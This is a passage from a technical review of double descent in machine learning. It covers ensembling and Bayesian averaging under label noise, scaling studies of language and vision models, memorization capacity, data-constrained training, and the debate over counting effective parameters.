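Other experiments give every network the same wrong labels. Wilson and Izmailov reported in 2020 that averaging independently trained networks can remove the peak. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel trained 64 convolutional networks at each width on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, changing only the initial weights and the order of the examples. When they averaged 32 or 64 networks, the error fell steadily with width. Averaging fewer networks didn't remove the peak completely.

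This agrees with the theory of random features, in which everything that diverges at the threshold depends jointly on the weights and the data, so averaging over the weights alone removes the divergence. It also shows that these networks can reach more than one solution at the threshold, because averaging over starting points would change nothing if training always reached the same one.

When Cheng and Spiegel replaced every label with a random class, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy but didn't remove it. The remaining peak may come from images for which none of the 16 networks predicted the test label, since cross-entropy is very large there. If each network confidently predicted one of ten classes at random, this would happen for roughly 19% of images (0.9 to the 16th power). So the remaining peak doesn't contradict the variance account.

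Cheng and Spiegel repeated Belkin et al.'s random forest experiment on MNIST and again found a second descent once they added trees. Adding trees is a form of averaging, so the second descent here comes from reducing variance.

### Bayesian averaging under random labels

Cheng and Spiegel's main comparison is between ordinary training and a Bayesian average. Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior, which puts more probability on weights that explain the labels well. The method then averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probability.

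Calculating this average exactly would take far too much computation, so they approximated it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls the weights slightly towards the prior, and adds random noise of a specific size. In the long run, the weights should spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran SGLD eight times for 200,000 steps at each width, discarded the first half of each run and kept ten snapshots from the second. The final prediction averages the class probabilities from all 80 snapshots.

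Their theory gives an upper limit on the excess test loss of an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the weights that give the training labels the highest probability. The limit is the sum of four terms.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Approximation and shift | How much worse the fit does on real data than on data generated by the best model of that size |
| Batch regret | The worst-case loss that even the best predictor must accept because it doesn't know the true weights |
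| Prior cost | The extra worst-case loss caused by the choice of prior |
| Gap to the Bayesian average | The largest extra loss of the single fit compared with the Bayesian average, over all models of that size |

Batch regret can't fall when a larger family of models contains the smaller one. If the sum of the four terms falls at large sizes, another term must be responsible, and Cheng and Spiegel suggest that it is mainly the gap to the Bayesian average. But the sum is only an upper bound on the loss, so the true loss could follow a different curve. Cheng and Spiegel didn't estimate batch regret, the prior cost or the largest gap for their networks.

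Random labels remove the first term, because the best prediction then gives each class a probability of 1/10, and a network of any width can do this by setting its last layer to zero. At width 14, near the threshold, the SGLD average had a test cross-entropy of 2.303, which equals log 10, the loss of this uniform prediction. Ordinary training gave 8.659, almost four times as much.

This experiment also isolates variance, although Cheng and Spiegel don't describe it in those terms. Nothing in the labels or the training distinguishes one class from another, so the average prediction over training sets and initial weights must give all ten classes the same probability. In the decomposition of cross-entropy described in the previous section, the bias is therefore log 10 at every width, and the rest of the loss is variance. For ordinary training at width 14, the variance is about 6.36. The loss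 curve for ordinary training, which rises to a pronounced peak near the threshold and then falls, is the variance plus log 10.

The identity holds on average over draws of the random labels, but all eight networks at each width used the same draw. The experiment also does not show how bias behaves when the labels depend on the inputs.

The fourfold difference doesn't come from averaging alone, however. The SGLD networks are also more strongly regularized than the ordinary ones, because the prior and the added noise discourage exact fitting. One would expect a loss of exactly log 10 from networks that mostly ignore the random labels. The ensembles of ordinarily trained networks are a better test of averaging alone, and they kept part of the peak under random labels.

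SGLD also approximates the posterior only roughly. Running it twice as long, or with smaller steps, changed the average's loss by at most 0.019 at the widths tested, but individual predictions shifted somewhat. With 20% label noise, the SGLD average again had no pronounced peak.

### How strongly predictions depend on the sample

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, directly measures how sensitive a classifier is to its training sample. The "expressed information" is the entropy of the predictions the classifier would make for one input if it were retrained many times on new samples. This entropy is zero if the predictions always agree and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit if they split evenly. It is a counterpart of variance for predicted classes.

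The experiment used random ReLU features and minimum-norm regression on 512 examples of an artificial two-class task with noisy labels. Nikolaou drew 40 training sets for each number of features.

| Features | Excess error rate | Expressed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| 528 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 0.099 | 0.57 |

Both quantities peaked close to p = n. Random guessing would give an excess error rate of 0.35 on this task, so the classifier at the peak was barely better than chance. The second descent stayed above the first minimum. On a set of handwritten digits with 20% label noise, the test error peaked at 0.88, and the expressed information reached 3.07 bits out of a possible 3.32.

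For two classes, a theorem in the paper relates excess error to expressed information. Let π be the probability that a retrained classifier differs from its most frequent prediction for an input, and let m be the gap between the true probabilities of the two classes at that input. The input contributes mπ to the excess error if the most frequent prediction is the better one, and m(1 − π) if it is not. Expressed information depends only on π and rises with it. As long as the most frequent predictions are right, the two peaks have to coincide, so the correlation of 0.99 that Nikolaou reports between them isn't independent evidence that one causes the other.

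The theorem doesn't determine how often the most frequent prediction is wrong, which is the counterpart of bias. In a separate experiment with eight learning methods on the same task, such mistakes accounted for about 4% of the excess error of interpolating classifiers on average. Adding more classifiers to a majority vote can't remove these mistakes, because the vote converges to the most frequent prediction.

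Nikolaou also proves that every classifier that fits its labels exactly stores the same amount of information about the label noise, about 305 bits in this experiment. Past the threshold, this amount stays constant while the error falls. Larger models therefore do better because the stored noise affects their predictions on new inputs less, not because they memorize less of it.

A ridge penalty of 0.01 removed both peaks. This fits the variance account, but the penalty also shrinks the regression output towards zero, which adds bias. Some of this shrinkage is harmless for a classifier that uses only the sign of the output, since halving every output doesn't change any predicted class. The experiment also can't show that label noise alone causes the peak. Each retraining drew new inputs as well as new labels, so the measured sensitivity includes the effects of both.

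## Models with no visible peak, and the dispute over parameter counts

The experiments in the previous section were designed to produce peaks, mostly by using noisy labels and small datasets. The largest studies of model size report no peak. Either such models have none, or the way researchers train them and plot the results hides it.

### Smooth curves at scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With plentiful data, test loss fell smoothly, by about 5% for every doubling of the parameters. They fitted the joint effect of N parameters and D tokens with

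L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^0.8 + D₀/D]^0.095,

where N₀ and D₀ are constants. With D fixed, this formula falls as N grows and then levels off, so it can't describe a peak. It also applies only to training that stops early, when test loss is lowest. Kaplan and colleagues saw no "jamming transition", a physicists' term for the change at the point of exact fitting, and noted that such transitions appear without early stopping.

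For image models, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) varied model size from 5 million to 2 billion parameters and training data from 1 million to 3 billion images. Error followed a power law in computing effort that flattened at both ends. But the curve joins only the best models at each level of effort, so it would leave out a model that did badly near a threshold. The paper also measured error after adapting the models to other tasks, and the theory doesn't describe that error. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation, since the performance it found to rise with scale was also on such tasks.

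A smooth published law is weak evidence that no peak exists, because fitting choices can also hide one. A widely used 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues, for training repeatedly on the same text, assumes that extra passes never raise the loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the law's developers left out most runs that overfitted. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained about 24,000 models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. With the amount of text fixed, the final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and a minority of runs showed double descent. Ni, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cut off the second peak before fitting their formula, because it allows only one descent.

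### More text than a model can store

The simplest reason for a missing peak is that large language models never come close to fitting their training data exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small transformers can store by training them on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

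Test loss peaked when the dataset's size in bits was close to this capacity. On ordinary web text, test loss likewise rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. This is a clear recent report of a peak in language models, although the models were small and the peak was plotted against the amount of data.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model starts to generalize when it can no longer memorize examples individually, because it must then share information between them. This can't explain why loss also falls on random strings, which have nothing useful in common. On random strings, as with random labels, the average prediction should be uniform at every dataset size, so any loss above that of a uniform guess is variance.

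By the same measurement, practical models are far from the peak. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, storing the dataset would take more than 4 trillion parameters. Models like this are still on the first descent, so their smooth improvement with size is not evidence about the second descent.

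### When text runs short

If an excess of data hides the peak, models trained on little data should show it. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained 12-layer transformers of increasing width on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. After 50 passes through the text, test loss rose to a peak at a width of about 400 for next-word models and about 600 for diffusion models. At greater widths it stayed high, with no pronounced second descent. When they stopped training each network at its best point, the rise disappeared.

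They conclude that the second descent seen in image classifiers may not apply to language models, but one tiny dataset isn't enough to establish that. They also located the interpolation threshold by the peak in test loss, so the experiment doesn't independently show where exact fitting began. Their weight decay of 0.1 is standard but much too weak for large models trained on little text.

Kim and colleagues showed this in the most direct test of the penalty explanation in language models. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting.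 Loss now fell steadily across all four sizes, close to

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. This agrees with the theory of optimally tuned ridge regression. But they trained no larger models with the standard setting, so the earlier rise could be one side of a peak or simply the right arm of a U.

A peak may also be missing because bias outweighs variance, as it did in most of the image classifiers of Yang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues measured part of the variance by averaging the log probabilities of several models that differed only in random seed, which gives exactly the average prediction in the cross-entropy decomposition. The loss extrapolated to infinitely many models of 300 million parameters was 3.34. Their formula gives about 3.60 for a single such model, so the seeds alone contribute a variance of about 0.26. That is more than the 0.17 by which the loss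 of a single model could fall if it grew without limit.

Variance is therefore not negligible in language models trained on little data. How it compares with bias is unknown, because much of the remaining 3.34 must come from the unpredictability of text. All the models were trained on the same text, so the measurement leaves out variance from drawing new text. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in large models with plentiful data.

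Training for longer doesn't reliably bring a second descent either. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest after 16 passes through a limited dataset and then rose steadily until training ended at pass 100. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), larger models began to overfit after fewer passes, and models trained on more text began to overfit later. The models' abilities usually began to decline long after their loss began to rise, so loss and the number of mistakes need not peak at the same time.

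A peak can also appear when only part of the training data repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites as its closest predecessor an experiment in which Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the training data and found that test loss did not change steadily. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) classes that result as double descent. One plausible explanation is that a model far too small to memorize all its training data can still be just large enough to memorize the repeated part.

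### Losses that never reach zero

The loss function also affects whether a second descent appears. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death, often using data from patients who left the study before the event happened. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2025) tested four kinds of neural survival model at increasing sizes. Training loss approached its lower limit in all four, but the test loss curves differed.

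| Model | Treatment of time | Test loss past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | Continuous | Falls clearly, but stays above its first minimum |
| DeepSurv | Continuous | Falls weakly |
| Nnet-Survival | Intervals | Dips briefly, then rises sharply |
| N-MTLR | Intervals | Dips briefly, then rises sharply |

The three researchers trace the differences to whether a model with finite weights can reach the lowest possible training loss. It can with squared error, but not with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. This loss is 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.00005 at m = 10, but it never reaches zero, so a model that already gets every training example right can keep lowering it by making its weights larger. Most survival losses behave similarly, and the researchers argue that this weakens or removes the second descent.

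The loss function can't be the only cause. Cross-entropy has the same property, yet it fell again past its peak in Yang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-34 networks. Yang and colleagues trained those networks with weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. So the effect of a loss function depends on the penalty and on when training stops.

### A peak far beyond the expected size

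Neural quantum states, used in quantum physics, do show a peak, but at a network size too large to be practical. A neural quantum state is a network that takes a configuration of N spins, each up or down, and outputs its amplitude, a number whose square gives the configuration's relative probability. There are 2^N configurations, so the method is useful only if the network has far fewer parameters than that.

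Moss, Orfi and colleagues (2026), in *Double descent*, studied 12 spins, for which one can compute all 4,096 amplitudes exactly, so the data contained no noise. They trained three-layer networks on the 3,072 configurations with the largest amplitudes and tested them on the rest. By the counting rule, a network with about 3,000 parameters should be able to fit these data, and the test loss should peak there. Instead the loss had its first minimum there and peaked at about 100,000 parameters.

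The spread of the test loss across ten random initializations peaked at about the same network size. This is consistent with a peak in variance, although it measures scatter in the loss rather than in the predictions. Some of the error may instead come from the unusual test set, which held only the smallest amplitudes. When Moss and colleagues split the configurations at random, the peak was lower and occurred in smaller networks. The result then depended heavily on the split. Networks trained on both of the most probable configurations, all up and all down, consistently did better than those trained on only one.

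Moss and colleagues conclude that practical networks of this kind are on the classical side of the peak, where making them larger can hurt. They trained on known amplitudes, whereas the usual method searches for the lowest-energy state without knowing them, so the result may not carry over. The result does show that predicting where the peak is from the number of parameters can be off by a factor of 30.

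### Two ways of adding parameters

Some statisticians object to the parameter count itself. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the tree, boosting and linear regression experiments in Belkin and colleagues' 2019 paper. They argue that in each plot, the way parameters are added changes at the peak.

The tree plot first increases the number of leaves per tree, then the number of trees. Boosting adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Its plot first increases the number of rounds, then the number of boosted models averaged together. When Curth and colleagues varied each quantity alone, the error was U-shaped or fell steadily as they added leaves or rounds, and fell steadily as they averaged more models. They could move the peak or remove it by switching at a different number of leaves.

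Linear regression has no such visible switch, since the only change is that the number of features grows. The switch is in the minimum-norm solution. For p > n, write the training table as X = USVᵀ, where S holds the n singular values, and the columns of V are the matching directions in feature space. The minimum-norm coefficients are

b = VS⁻¹Uᵀy.

Replacing each input x with the n features z = Vᵀx turns the training table into XV = US. This table is square, so only one exact fit exists, with coefficients S⁻¹Uᵀy. Its prediction is zᵀS⁻¹Uᵀy = xᵀVS⁻¹Uᵀy, the same as before. Past the threshold, the model therefore always fits n coefficients. Extra raw features only change the n directions, which are chosen without using the outputs and are called principal components when the features have mean zero.

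The invented example from the first section shows how this helps. With two features, the directions are roughly the sum and difference of those features, and the difference barely varies between the two examples. With the third feature included, the directions become roughly the sum of the first two features and the third feature itself. The model no longer uses the troublesome difference, and it still fits only two coefficients.

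Curth and colleagues fitted random features of 10,000 MNIST images, varying the number of components and the number of excess features separately. Raising only the number of components gave a U-shaped error curve, while raising only the number of excess features lowered the error throughout. The usual plot raises the number of components to 10,000 and then adds excess features. When they switched at 5,000 components instead, the peak moved, and switching back and forth could create several peaks.

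### Counting effective parameters

To compare all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, f̂(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. They define the effective number of parameters as

n × the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs x.

For ordinary least squares, this equals p at the training inputs. At new inputs it can be very different. In the earlier weak-features example, with 40 training examples and 100 true features, the formulas for linear regression give these values:

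| Features p | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.53 |
| 80 | 40 | 41 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.63 |

Past the interpolation threshold, the count at new inputs falls even though the model has more features. By this count, the 100-feature model is simpler than the 20-feature one. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count in their experiments, all three double descent curves turned back into U-shapes.

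The argument is consistent with the variance peak at p = n. If the weights sᵢ(x) are fixed, label noise gives the prediction a variance of σ²Σ sᵢ(x)². The effective number of parameters at new inputs is therefore this variance multiplied by n/σ², so both peak at p = n. Curth and colleagues interpret moving along the second axis as mainly reducing variance. Their way of moving the peak also fits this account, because regression on fewer than n components discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which cause the variance to diverge.

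Plotting risk against the effective number of parameters also doesn't put all the models on one curve. Models with 20 and 80 features have almost the same effective number of parameters, but their excess risks are 1.68 and 0.85 because their biases are 0.80 and 0.40. Curth and colleagues therefore draw a separate U-shaped curve for each number of excess features, and the curves get lower as that number grows. Along the usual path from 42 to 100 features, bias and variance both fall, so there is no trade-off between them when choosing a model size in that range. The effective number of parameters can't explain why variance falls, because it is itself a rescaled variance. It is still useful for choosing between models, since it can be computed at new inputs without their labels.

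It is an open question whether the argument extends to deep networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately left out. The argument does cover networks with a frozen random first layer, because these are linear regressions on random features. In a network that learns its features, the directions depend partly on the outputs, so the step from p features to n fixed components no longer holds. Widening such a network may combine both ways of adding parameters, but nobody has yet separated the two as cleanly as in regression.

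### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson agrees that parameter counts are a poor measure of complexity, but draws a different conclusion. He argues that double descent dates back to at least 1989 and is not specific to deep learning. In his view, it results from combining a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones. His basic example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses higher-order terms only when the data require them. Averaged over 100 fits, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every sample size he tried.

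His formal support is a bound on the error of a model that one can compress to K bits. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out small terms,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)].

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error. At 2,500 bits the margin is 13 points. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network can have a better guarantee if it compresses to fewer bits. The actual test error can be far below the bound.

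Wilson explains the second descent by the greater number of flat solutions in large models, meaning solutions whose weights can change without much effect on the loss. He tracks this with the effective dimensionality of the loss curvature,

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix and α is a constant. In his plots for a ResNet-18 and a linear model, this quantity rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test loss.

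Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression effective dimensionality doesn't fall past p = n, and they are right for uncorrelated features of equal variance. Past that point there are n nonzero eigenvalues. They get larger as p grows, so each term in the sum moves closer to 1 and the sum rises towards n. Rescaling the features to keep the average eigenvalue constant doesn't help, because the eigenvalues then bunch together, which also raises the sum. Effective dimensionality therefore can't be a general explanation of the second descent.

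This objection does not refute the idea of a soft preference. The minimum-norm rule is such a preference, but it can act only when the model has several exact fits to choose from, and at the threshold there is only one. Wilson also calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, because ensembles and his penalized polynomial can keep both bias and variance low. That is compatible with a variance peak in models without a suitable preference.

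### Does the peak matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar, two of the three researchers behind the effective-parameter argument, return to double descent in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They count it among the "edge cases" that attract much research but rarely trouble practitioners. They suggest that regularization is why it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. They think explaining such an effect for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

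Jeffares and van der Schaar nevertheless credit double descent with useful by-products. It led Heckel and Yilmaz to a rule for setting learning rates layer by layer, prompted a new measure of the gap between training and test performance, and made researchers reconsider memorization and the bias-variance trade-off. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using such effects to test broad theories of deep learning instead of inventing a separate explanation for each.

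The argument that double descent is irrelevant in practice is strongest for models trained on far more text than they can store, although the amount of data explains the missing peak in these models at least as well as regularization does. The argument is weaker where data are scarce, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, who cite the regression theory of double descent to support their use of stronger weight decay.
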